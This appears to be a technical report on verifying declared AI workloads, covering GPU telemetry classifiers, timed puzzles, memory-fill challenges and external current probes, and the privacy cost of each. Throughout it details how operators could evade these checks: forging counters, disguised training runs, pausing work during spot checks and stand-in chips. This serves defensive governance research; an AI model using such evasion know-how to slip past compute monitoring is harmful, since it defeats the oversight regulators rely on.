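# Verifying AI Workloads and Deployed Models: Hardware Probes, Model Fingerprints and Their Privacy Cost

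## What is being verified and what must stay private

AI verification means checking a claim about an AI system, or about the computers that run it, without relying on the word of whoever makes the claim. It may concern how a company trained a model, which safety tests the model passed, or what a particular chip is currently doing. Customers, regulators, and governments that want an AI agreement with a rival they distrust all have reasons to check such claims. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds the condition that the check must not compromise the system's security or its owner's proprietary information, which accounts for much of the difficulty.

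A company that runs a data centre might state that a certain GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) is used only to serve an approved language model, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The company is the operator, its statement is the declaration, and whoever wants to check it is the verifier. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls such checks "inference-only verification", inference being the field's usual word for serving, and notes that they could support a coordinated global pause on training, in which countries could keep using their existing models while each confirmed that the others were not building new ones. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, gives the same two claims as examples, that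 the chips run only inference and that the model being served has passed certain evaluations.

To check a declaration, the verifier could clamp a current sensor around the GPU's power cable, send test prompts to the model, rerun some of the model's recorded work on a trusted machine, or ask for a cryptographic proof. A probe is any hardware measurement or model query used to check a declaration. The choice of probe depends on which part of the declaration the verifier doubts.

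### Four questions behind one declaration

The operator's single sentence contains several claims, and one can be false while the rest hold.

The coarsest property to verify is whether a GPU is training or serving a model. This matters because some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but not serving. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat it as a yes-or-no question about each monitored GPU. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tests whether the GPU's electrical behaviour matches the work the operator declared. An alarm indicates only a mismatch, so the undeclared work could be training or ordinary scientific computing.

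An operator that only serves models can still serve the wrong one, perhaps a cheaper model than the customer paid for or one that nobody approved. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) addresses this kind of substitution. Its method relies on the substitute behaving quite differently from the original, so a lightly retrained copy is harder to detect. Substitution can also happen without bad faith. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that companies continually update their large commercial models and often replace old versions without notice.

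Another thing to verify is how the model is configured. Two services can load the same model and still behave differently because one of them stores it at lower numerical precision, cuts off long prompts, inserts hidden instructions before the user's text or runs without a safety filter. A regulator's approval of a model with its safety filter on does not cover running it with the filter off.

The hardware claim covers a chip's type, identity and location. It matters because of export controls. The United States restricts where its companies may sell high-end AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues described those chips as easy to smuggle, with no way at the time to know where one had gone after export. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to install its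 Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of GPUs and already covers more than 100,000 of them. These checks don't settle the other questions, because a GPU can be in its declared location and still be training a forbidden model.

Even correct answers to all four questions leave others unanswered. Reuel and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against a stated condition, from assessment, which evaluates how capable or harmful the system is. A verifier can confirm that the approved model is running without learning whether it deserved approval. A check on one GPU also covers only that GPU. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power comply and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres.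 The second task requires evidence from outside the declared machines.

### How a GPU trains and serves a model

Verifiers can hope to tell these activities apart because each loads the chip differently. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To run it, the GPU multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text, layer after layer, producing intermediate results called activations. Most of this multiplication happens in tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers. The weights sit in the GPU's own memory, which Rahman and Tajdari list as 141 GB on Nvidia's H200 and 192 GB on the newer B200. Operators split larger models across several GPUs. Speed depends on how fast the tensor cores can multiply and how fast the memory can supply them with data, and which of these is the limit varies with the kind of work.

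Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A standard formula turns logits *z* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The serving software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, usually with some randomness, so an honest operator can return different answers to the same prompt.

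Training repeats one step many times, and the step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and the software measures how wrong its predictions were. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers and computes how a small change to each trainable weight would alter the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Serving involves only forward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the most distinctive part of training, because it mainly moves numbers in and out of memory and the GPU briefly draws less power.

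Serving has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, which keeps the tensor cores busy, so their speed limits how fast this phase runs. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the weights again for comparatively little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is the limit. A GPU honestly used for serving therefore shows at least two normal patterns, plus idling, and a verifier who knows only one of them will raise false alarms about the others.

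Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per weight, 500 GB at 8 bits and 250 GB at 4. The weights alone need at least eight H200s at 16 bits but fit on two at 4 bits, and serving the model also takes working memory. The smaller version gives somewhat different answers, but it is cheaper to run, so an operator has a motive to declare one precision and serve another.

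### What a check can expose

A verifier with enough access to the machine to settle any of these questions could also see things the operator has good reason to keep secret. Reuel and colleagues write that a verification scheme must "uphold privacy of both user data and intellectual property". These two requirements protect different people, and a scheme can meet one while failing the other.

The weights are the most valuable single item. Whoever copies them has the model, without the cost of training it, and can run it with its safeguards removed. The operator loses its investment, and if the model has dangerous capabilities the public bears some of the risk. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on treaties between rival states, assumes as its worst case that the verifier is itself a hostile government, allied with its own companies and out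 to steal weights, code and training data. (The *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* draft makes the mirror-image assumption about the operator, that it is a state trying to cheat.)

A model's architecture and training methods are worth less to a thief than a working copy of the model, but they are much smaller and easier to steal. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they are connected. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats the privacy of inputs, weights and architecture as three separate goals, and notes that many cryptographic systems that hide the weights still reveal the architecture. Such leaks harm the operator, because competitors can skip experiments that it paid for.

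Training data may contain personal records, licensed works or material that a company bought in confidence, so exposing it can harm the people it describes and the owners of the material as well as the operator. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that models are known to reveal sensitive information from their training sets. A verifier who obtains the weights therefore also obtains some of the data.

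Prompts and answers belong to users, who are not party to the check and may never hear of it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites reports that data brokers sold searchable chatbot transcripts, harvested through browser extensions, which included patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. That leak was unrelated to verification, but a verifier's archive of prompts would hold the same sort of text, and a leak from it would be just as bad for the patients.

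Operators and governments have other secrets to protect. Amodo would also withhold evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information.

Protecting one of these items can endanger another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence against smuggling weights out in the model's answers. The operator logs every input and output, and an isolated server reruns a random subset to check whether the answers match. This makes the weights safer but creates a complete log of what users wrote.

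### Privacy cost and its ceiling

The privacy cost of a probe is what it reveals, beyond the answer to the question asked, to the verifier or to anyone who later obtains the verifier's records. A probe with no privacy cost would meet the cryptographic standard of zero knowledge, under which the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

This definition is stricter than it may look. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings of power, temperature and utilisation privacy-preserving because collecting them involves no access to weights, training data or code, but this leaves open what someone could infer from the readings afterwards. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attack studies that recovered architectures, weights and users' text from side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that carry information about it.

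There is one limit on inference that holds for every probe, however clever the analyst. A record of *n* bits cannot carry more than *n* bits of information about a secret, and no processing of the record can add any. In the notation of information theory, where S is the secret, R the record and V anything computed from the record alone:

I(S; V) ≤ I(S; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ n

I(S; R) is the average number of bits by which the record reduces uncertainty about the secret, and H(R) is the information content of the record. The left-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality.

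Kimpson sampled a GPU's supply current 199,808 times a second at 16 bits per sample, which produces about 3.2 million bits a second. A model with 1 TB of weights contains 8 trillion bits, so the recording would have to run for at least 29 days to hold a complete copy. An information barrier is a device that would keep the sensor's measurements inside and release only a verdict, such as "consistent with the declaration". If it released one bit a second, releasing 8 trillion bits would take about 250,000 years.

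| What the verifier receives | Bits per second | Time to reach 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current samples at 10 million a second, the rate Gargiulo and Kulp used | 160 million | 14 hours |
| Current samples at the rate Kimpson used | 3.2 million | 29 days |
| Nine readings from the chip once a second, as Rahman and Tajdari collected | 288 | about 880 years |
| One verdict bit a second | 1 | about 250,000 years |

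(The top row assumes 16 bits per sample and the chip readings 32 bits each.)

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Nobody has shown that 29 days of current samples yield a model's weights. The samples are noisy and repetitive, and each combines the activity of a whole chip into a single number. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still recognised workloads nearly as well when they kept only one in 256 samples, so most of the record was redundant for that purpose.

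Theft could also take less than 29 days. A thief may be content with a 4-bit copy of the model, which is a quarter of the size and would take about a week. Since 1 TB does not fit on one H200, the verifier might well have a sensor on each of eight GPUs, which would cut the time for the full copy to under four days. A very low ceiling on the data rate is strong protection against the theft of something large, but a high ceiling shows only that this argument offers no protection.

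The argument offers almost no reassurance about small secrets. According to Reuel and colleagues, access to a model's logits is enough to extract its hidden dimension, the number of values the model carries for each token from layer to layer, although they add that the practical threat is unclear. Any hidden dimension below 65,536 fits in 16 bits, the size of one current sample. Whether a named patient's file was in the training data is a single bit. The worst case is probably a cryptographic key. A thief who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only a 256-bit key to decrypt all 8 trillion bits, and at one bit a second the key would leak in a little over four minutes.

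It matters who chooses the questions, because a verifier who may ask anything can use every question to learn a secret, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore requires both sides to agree in advance on what the check will disclose and in what format.

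## Usage counters and timed tests on the chip

Nvidia's GPUs already report their utilization, temperature and memory use, and a verifier can collect these readings without extra equipment. The verifier can also give the GPU a task and time the result, which will arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work.

### Recognising training from nine readings

A chip's telemetry is the set of readings it reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari collected theirs through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), a software interface for monitoring Nvidia GPUs. Once a second they recorded nine values: the share of time the processor was busy, the share of time the memory was busy, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the rates of data entering and leaving the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the server. Polling these counters did not measurably slow the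 work.

The 1,404 recordings cover nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and total about 117 GPU-hours. In 867 of the recordings the GPU was training a model and in 352 it was running a finished one. In the other 185 it was doing something else, such as simulating physics, mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or sitting idle.

Training does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory, but a simple threshold on this ratio does not separate it from other work. When Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, 101 of them fell in the same range as training. Prefill in particular looks like training by this measure because it handles many tokens at once.

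Their classifier therefore relies on how the readings change over time. It computes 166 numbers from 30 seconds of telemetry. These include averages, spreads, how closely a signal repeats itself after 1 to 20 seconds, and whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. The classifier passes them to a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of threshold questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and the software learns the thresholds from labelled examples.

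The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on recordings it had not learned from. It detected 98.9% of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time, whichever model they left out. When it learned from only one consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A regulator would need a varied set of reference recordings, but perhaps not one from every type of chip.

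Those figures depend on the examples the classifier has learned from, which matters most when an operator is trying to hide something. Of the training recordings, 421 were of disguised training, in 20 families of disguise that Rahman and Tajdari developed over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, they left one family at a time out of the classifier's examples, then tested it on that family. Detection averaged 92.2% and exceeded 90% for 15 of the 20 families. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for a family designed with access to an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected every family once it had examples of that family to learn from.

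How serious a problem the 42.6% detection rate is depends on how the misses are distributed across runs. A hidden training run that lasts for days gives the classifier thousands of windows. If it flags 43% of each such run's windows, against 3% for honest work, the operator will be distinguishable within minutes. But if it misses some runs in every window, watching them for longer does not help. The published rate is an average over three variants of the disguise, so it is compatible with both cases.

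Disguises that spread the work over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging for a regulator, since large training runs need many GPUs. But the largest machine in the experiments had eight, and frontier training runs use thousands, connected by network equipment that Rahman and Tajdari did not test. They also did not record a GPU serving many users at once, as GPUs in commercial AI services do. So the 3.06% might not hold in a real data centre, where someone would have to investigate each false alarm.

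### What the nine readings reveal

This telemetry's data rate is too low to copy a large model's weights, so Rahman and Tajdari are right to call it privacy-preserving in that respect. But a competitor or a foreign government could learn other facts from the readings that take much less data to convey, and several of them are easy to extract.

| Reading | Model size | Load and working hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
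| Memory in use | An upper limit on the weights held on that GPU, and often a good estimate just after loading | When the operator loads, replaces or removes a model |
| Data entering over PCIe | The total during loading approximates the size of the weights | When new work or training data arrives |
| Data leaving over PCIe | Bursts during training may be saved copies of the model | How often a training run saves its progress |
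| Power draw | Little by itself | When the GPU is working, and how hard |
| Processor busy time | Little by itself | When the GPU is working |
| Memory busy time | Little by itself | A hint of the balance between prefill and decode |
| Temperature | Nothing | Mostly repeats the power reading after a delay, and adds something about the cooling |
| Processor clock | Nothing | When the chip is idle, or slows down to stay within heat or power limits |
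| Memory clock | Nothing, although it helps to identify the chip type | Whether the chip is idle |

(The table follows from what each counter measures. It does not report an experiment on how accurately someone could infer these things.)

Memory in use is probably the most sensitive counter. Suppose eight H200s that always work together each report 125 GB in use just after loading a model. The total is about 1 TB, which would fit a model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each or one with a trillion at 8 bits, so an outsider has narrowed the size to a couple of candidates from eight readings. The estimate gets worse later, because serving software often reserves most of the remaining memory for the conversations it is handling, and then every model seems to fill the chip.

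The load readings reveal more about the operator's business. Adding up processor busy time across all of a company's serving GPUs for a month gives a curve of customer demand, which shows the time zones its customers live in, whether a new product has caught on and how much capacity lies idle. For training, the readings show how many chips took part and for how long. If 10,000 H100s train for 90 days, and each achieves about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run amounts to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator may need that figure because rules on AI training often set thresholds in operations, as did the US reporting rule that lapsed in January 2025, which used 10²⁶. If the regulator asked only whether the GPUs were training, the operator loses privacy unnecessarily by revealing the size of the run.

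These nine readings pose less risk to individual users. In one second a busy GPU can generate hundreds of tokens for many people, and each reading combines all of that activity. However, attacks can recover secrets from hardware counters, and this report discusses them later with other leaks from hardware signals.

An operator could also withhold part of the record without making the check useless. Rahman and Tajdari designed a version of the classifier for deployment that works in two stages. The first checks whether the GPU is doing AI work at all, and depends heavily on the absolute levels of memory and power. The second checks whether that work is training, and uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals. If both sides already agree that a machine runs AI models, the verifier might need only the second stage. The operator could then rescale the memory readings before handing them over,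 which would hide the size of the model but not the hours the machine was working.

### Finer counters and encrypted totals

NVML readings cannot show whether a service is running a large model or a cheaper small one that fills the same memory, but more detailed counters can help. A GPU runs a sequence of small programs called kernels, each of which might perform one matrix multiplication. Nvidia's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can count the operations and memory traffic in each kernel. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to check claims about a model's size.

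The method works because the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication depends on the size of the matrices. In a language model, the hidden dimension determines those sizes, and the number of layers determines the number of multiplications. The code published with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, looks for model dimensions that would account for the counter readings. To test a claim that a model has at least a certain size, it searches for a smaller model that would have produced the same readings, and the claim fails if it finds one. The experiments set the claimed minimum at 0.75 times the true size, where the check should pass, and at 1.25 times, where it should fail. A similar test covers claims about a model's maximum size.

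Reading these counters is slow. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* uses 24 counters per kernel and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. They also quote an accuracy of 87–93% for distinguishing types of inference work, which is a different task from putting limits on a model's size. A slowdown this large makes continuous monitoring of a commercial service impractical. Spot checks are more plausible, since the sept-usc experiments on minimum model size profiled the generation of only two tokens. However, an operator who expects a spot check can run the declared model while it takes place.

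The raw counters reveal more than NVML's, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "privacy-preserving". The check depends on the counts changing with the hidden dimension and the number of layers, so anyone who has the counts can run the same search to estimate both. To keep its architecture secret, an operator would have to withhold the counters from the verifier and release only whether a matching model exists.

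*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) collects detailed GPU profiles so that chip designers can learn how customers use GPUs without learning what any one customer runs. Each GPU profiles only one kernel in 10,000, which slowed 154 test applications by 0.045% on average. Profiling one kernel in 1,000 slowed them by 7.55%. The computer hosting the GPU compiles the samples into histograms, encrypts them and sends them through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.

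An intermediate server then adds up the histograms without being able to read them. *Penrose* uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encryption of their sum:

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

If three GPUs contribute counts of 5, 2 and 9, the server multiplies the three encrypted values and passes the result to the chip designer, who holds the decryption key and learns only that the total is 16. The arithmetic is light enough for one server to handle 100,000 GPUs. The server groups histograms that belong together using a hash of the order in which the application ran its kernels. A hash is a short code computed from data, and nobody can recover the data from it. The hashes still matched more than 95% of samples to the right application.

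*Penrose* shows that detailed profiling can have low overhead and be fairly private, but its privacy comes from mixing many users' data together. A verifier usually wants to know what one named operator is doing, which data with the names removed would not show. The encrypted addition could still be useful when the verifier needs only a total, such as how many of an operator's GPUs are training, and not which ones.

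Anyone who has a copy of an application can compute its hash and recognise it elsewhere, which weakens the hashes as a privacy measure but could help verification. McDougall and colleagues accept this for public software, and propose that developers of private software add a secret value before hashing. They also assume that all participants follow the protocol, even if curious about each other's data. The basic system does not stop a GPU owner from submitting an invented histogram, and an operator with something to hide has a strong incentive to do so.

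### Why an operator can forge the readings

A sensor on the chip produces a reading, which the chip's built-in software passes to the driver on the server. The NVML library then hands it to a monitoring program, which sends it to the verifier. An operator that controls the server controls most of this path and can change the readings. The readings also don't prove which chip they came from or when, so the verifier can't tell a recording of last week's honest work from a fresh one. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

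This matters less when the party under suspicion rents its hardware from a cloud company. The customer controls only its own software, and the cloud company can read the counters from a part of the system that the customer cannot reach. The readings are then as trustworthy as the cloud company. If the operator owns the machines, as the largest AI companies and governments often do, verifiers cannot rely on the 98.2% accuracy unless somebody protects the telemetry.

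Rahman and Tajdari set out what that protection would require. The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key stored in its hardware and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot pass off old readings as new. The server must also prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program, not a copy that reports everything as harmless. They say that someone still has to build these hardware mechanisms, and they conclude that detecting training has become a problem of hardware security.

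The power readings seem reliable when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's measurements with NVML's. During ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the GPU reported. However, according to a note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on the old Fermi and Kepler generations, and none for the total-energy counter on the chip used in the A100. The comparison with the plug also suggests a way to catch forgeries, since an operator that invents power readings has to make them agree with any meter the verifier installs outside the machine.

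### Timing a task on the chip

Monfared and colleagues start from the assumption that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy, and try to do without the chip's readings altogether. The verifier sends a task that the GPU can finish in time only if the hardware is present and free enough to do the work. The answer must be correct, and the average time over many rounds must stay below a limit. If the verifier demands at least λ completed rounds a second, and R rounds take S seconds in total, the GPU passes when

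S / R ≤ 1 / λ

Monfared and colleagues built three tasks that load different parts of the chip. One is a hash puzzle like those used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target value, which it can do only by trying one input after another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. The verifier can check the answer by computing a single hash. The researchers chose a hash function that also uses a lot of memory, to make it harder for the operator to pass the puzzle to a cheaper kind of chip.

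The time a GPU takes to solve one puzzle depends so much on luck that it is almost useless for measuring the GPU's speed. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an answer that takes twice as long as expected is quite ordinary. Averaging the times for n puzzles reduces the relative error to 1/√n. The verifier therefore needs about 900 answers to detect a 10% slowdown with a margin of three standard errors.

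The verifiable delay function is more predictable. The GPU takes a number x and squares it again and again, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N:

x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2^T) (mod N)

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up a chain. Monfared and colleagues ran many independent chains of up to about a million steps in parallel to occupy the whole GPU. The solution times clustered tightly and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

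Neither task uses the tensor cores, so Monfared and colleagues built a third puzzle out of matrix multiplications. On an H100 they used square matrices with 32,768 rows, where each multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check a product C = A × B without repeating the multiplication by using Freivalds' algorithm. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less arithmetic. One comparison misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so the five they used all miss it at most once in 32.

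The researchers ran language models on the same GPU as the tasks to test whether delays in the tasks could reveal AI work. On a T4, a small data-centre chip with 16 GB of memory, hash puzzles slowed moderately alongside TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights that took up about 2 GB, and slowed more alongside Qwen2.5-7B, which took up about 9 GB. The delay function also slowed on the T4, by an amount that depended on both the model's size and how much it used the general-purpose cores. On the H100, the matrix puzzles slowed more with larger models because the puzzles and the models competed for the tensor cores.

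These results establish an ordering but not a usable test. Monfared and colleagues plot the spread of solution times, but they do not set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure the rates of false alarms and missed detections. The verifier also needs to know the fastest time an honest GPU could achieve. If an operator writes a version of the puzzle program that takes 20% less time than the verifier's own, the operator can use the GPU for other work a fifth of the time and still pass.

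An operator can also beat a puzzle sent only occasionally by pausing its other work, answering at full speed and then resuming. These tasks therefore have to run continuously, which uses a lot of computing resources. In ten-minute trials alongside working language models, all three tasks raised the GPU's power use and took up memory, and the hash puzzles and delay functions noticeably slowed the models' token generation.

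### Checking what fills the memory

Monfared and colleagues get around this with a test of memory, which an operator cannot free as quickly as it can pause a computation. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. At a random moment, up to two minutes after the previous check, it sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must combine that number with the stored data and return a hash. Random data doesn't compress, so the operator can make room for a large model only by moving some of the data elsewhere, usually to the server's main memory. When the next check arrives, that data has to come back over the PCIe link. The extra delay is approximately

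ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data that the operator moved and B is the bandwidth of the link. For 10 GB and a link that carries 64 GB a second, the delay is about 0.16 seconds. Reading the same 10 GB from the GPU's own memory, at 3.35 TB a second, takes about 3 milliseconds. A difference that large is easy to measure over a network.

The formula is only a rough guide, so a verifier would have to calibrate the test on a real machine before setting a deadline. For 60 GB of data, the formula predicts a delay of 0.94 seconds, but Monfared and colleagues measured a gap of somewhat more than 0.35 seconds on an H100. That gap was still large enough to tell the two cases apart easily. Small violations are harder to catch. By the formula, moving 1 GB adds only about 16 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay could hide.

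The test also worked with real models loaded in memory. Qwen2.5-72B was too large to share the H100's memory with the test data, so some of the data spilled into the server's memory and the answer was noticeably late. Smaller models fit in the remaining space and caused less delay.

Passing the test therefore limits how large a hidden model can be, but it does not show what the GPU is doing with the rest of its memory. If 60 GB of an 80 GB chip holds random data, the operator can still train or run a model that fits in the other 20 GB. An honest operator faces the same limit, so the test is poorly suited to a GPU that is supposed to be serving a large model. It suits chips that the operator has declared idle or has promised to use only for small jobs.

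An identical GPU elsewhere could also take the test for the one under suspicion. It could store the random data, compute the hash and send back only the short answer, which adds little delay. Monfared and colleagues explicitly accept this possibility. They tie the answer to the chip's model through small differences in how GPUs round numbers, a fingerprint that a later section covers, but two chips of the same model round alike. A verifier can rule out a stand-in only by testing all of the operator's chips at the same time, and would still miss any undeclared chip.

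### What a hash and a time reveal

In the memory test, the verifier receives a hash and learns how long it took to arrive. The hash contains no secret information because it is computed entirely from the random data and the random number that the verifier supplied, so the verifier can work out the right answer in advance. The matrix puzzle may require the operator to return a whole matrix, since Freivalds' algorithm needs one, but that matrix also depends only on the challenge.

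Only the time each answer takes can carry information about the operator. If answers take up to a second and the verifier records the time to the nearest millisecond, there are 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits per answer. One check a minute comes to 14,400 bits a day, compared with almost 25 million for the nine NVML readings. Copying 1 TB of weights at 14,400 bits a day would take about 1.5 million years.

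Even ten bits a minute is enough to reveal a daily routine. The slowdowns that let a verifier detect a hidden model also reveal information about a permitted one. Late answers show when the GPU is busy, and an outsider who has timed known models on the same type of chip could guess roughly how large the permitted model is. Sending several kinds of puzzle would also show whether the load falls mainly on the tensor cores or on the general-purpose ones. Monfared and colleagues suggest that delays could reveal a GPU's location or show that two customers are secretly sharing it. Either fact would help some verifiers, but an operator might not have agreed to disclose it. The researchers list privacy leakage among the questions that a future protocol would have to address.

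The verifier can reduce the leak by keeping less of the timing record. A trusted timer that reports only whether each answer met the deadline would release one bit instead of ten. Running fewer checks would also reduce the leak, but would leave longer gaps in which to hide work.

The operator may object more to losing memory, electricity and output than to losing privacy. The memory test uses almost no extra power and barely slows a model that fits in the remaining memory, but it occupies most of an expensive chip's memory for as long as the monitoring lasts. The continuous puzzles leave more memory free but use more electricity and reduce the chip's output.

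All of these tests also require the operator to run a program specified by the verifier on machines that hold the operator's weights and its users' conversations. A malicious program could try to read this data, or measure the timing of neighbouring work from inside the chip. The operator can avoid most of this risk by writing the program itself, because the verifier checks only the answer and the time taken. The verifier must then allow for the possibility that the operator's version is faster than its own.

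A timed test can expose a forged reading. If an operator's telemetry shows an empty GPU, the verifier can fill 60 GB of its memory with random data and check at random moments that the data is still there. The operator cannot pass these checks while keeping a large model loaded. The test helps much less when the operator says the GPU is serving a large model, because secret training would keep the GPU just as busy and its memory just as full.

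## Measuring power draw from outside the chip

An operator can forge the readings a GPU reports about itself, and timed tests do little to expose training on a GPU that is supposed to be busy. The current in the GPU's supply cable is harder to fake. It changes with the chip's workload, and the verifier can measure it with its own equipment.

### A coil around the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both measured current with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of finely wound wire without an iron core. An inspector can open the loop and close it around a live cable without cutting or unplugging anything. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, and the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

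v = M × dI/dt

Here I is the current and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. A circuit sums the voltage over time to recover the current's waveform, and a digitiser turns the result into a stream of numbers.

A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so this kind of probe cannot measure average power. The researchers instead tracked how strongly the current fluctuated, which changes from one phase of the work to the next. The probe used in both studies responds to fluctuations between 34 Hz and 30 MHz. The researchers clamped its coil around the GPU's auxiliary power cable, so it missed any current the GPU drew through its PCIe slot.

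The signal goes from the cable to the coil to the verifier's digitiser, bypassing the operator's software. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project proposal that builds on Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, proposes moving to external sensors because NVML readings could be spoofed. The operator can still alter the current by altering the work, but this usually slows training, whereas forging a log takes almost no effort. The operator might also tamper with the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware, and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

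### Why a weight update shows up as a dip

During the forward and backward passes of training, the tensor cores work almost without pause and the current signal stays fairly flat. The signal drops during the optimiser update, which does very little arithmetic on a great deal of data. For example, a model might have 8 billion weights and be trained with the widely used Adam optimiser and 16-bit numbers throughout. For every weight, the GPU reads four numbers from memory (the weight, the result of the backward pass and two running averages) and writes three of them back. That moves about 112 GB, which takes an H200 about 23 milliseconds at its full memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB a second. The update needs roughly a hundred billion operations, against about 200 trillion for the two passes on a batch of 4,096 tokens, so the tensor cores are almost idle for those 23 milliseconds.

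Gargiulo and Kulp wrote a rule that looks for this event directly. It measures the strength of the signal in half-millisecond steps, averages it over 20 milliseconds, and compares the lowest average in the recording with the typical level:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms average) / (median level)

A steady run of forward passes gives a dip depth near zero. Recordings of training under the hardest disguise tested had a median depth of 0.68, although the optimiser update took up only about 1% of the five seconds. An idle GPU can also produce a deep dip, so the rule checks the frequencies within the dip. During an optimiser update, more than half of the signal's power lies below 10 kHz, while an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz.

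### Recognising training from five seconds of current

The main detector in Gargiulo and Kulp's study is a random forest with the same two stages as the telemetry classifier. It uses 30 features of the signal, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe how its strength varies over time.

The researchers recorded 930 five-second traces from one H200 at 10 million samples a second. The traces cover 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running forward passes and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory or sitting idle. When tested on models it had not learned from, the classifier correctly identified 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work, compared with 55% if every trace were labelled "training".

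A verifier could use a much slower digitiser, because almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. That rate is enough to represent frequencies up to 19 kHz. A lower sampling rate may also limit what the verifier can learn about the operator's secrets, which the next section considers.

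They then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. It caught the remaining disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the uncertainty across models, and the dip rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the models where the researchers measured it. These detection rates are encouraging, but they cover only the disguises that the researchers thought of.

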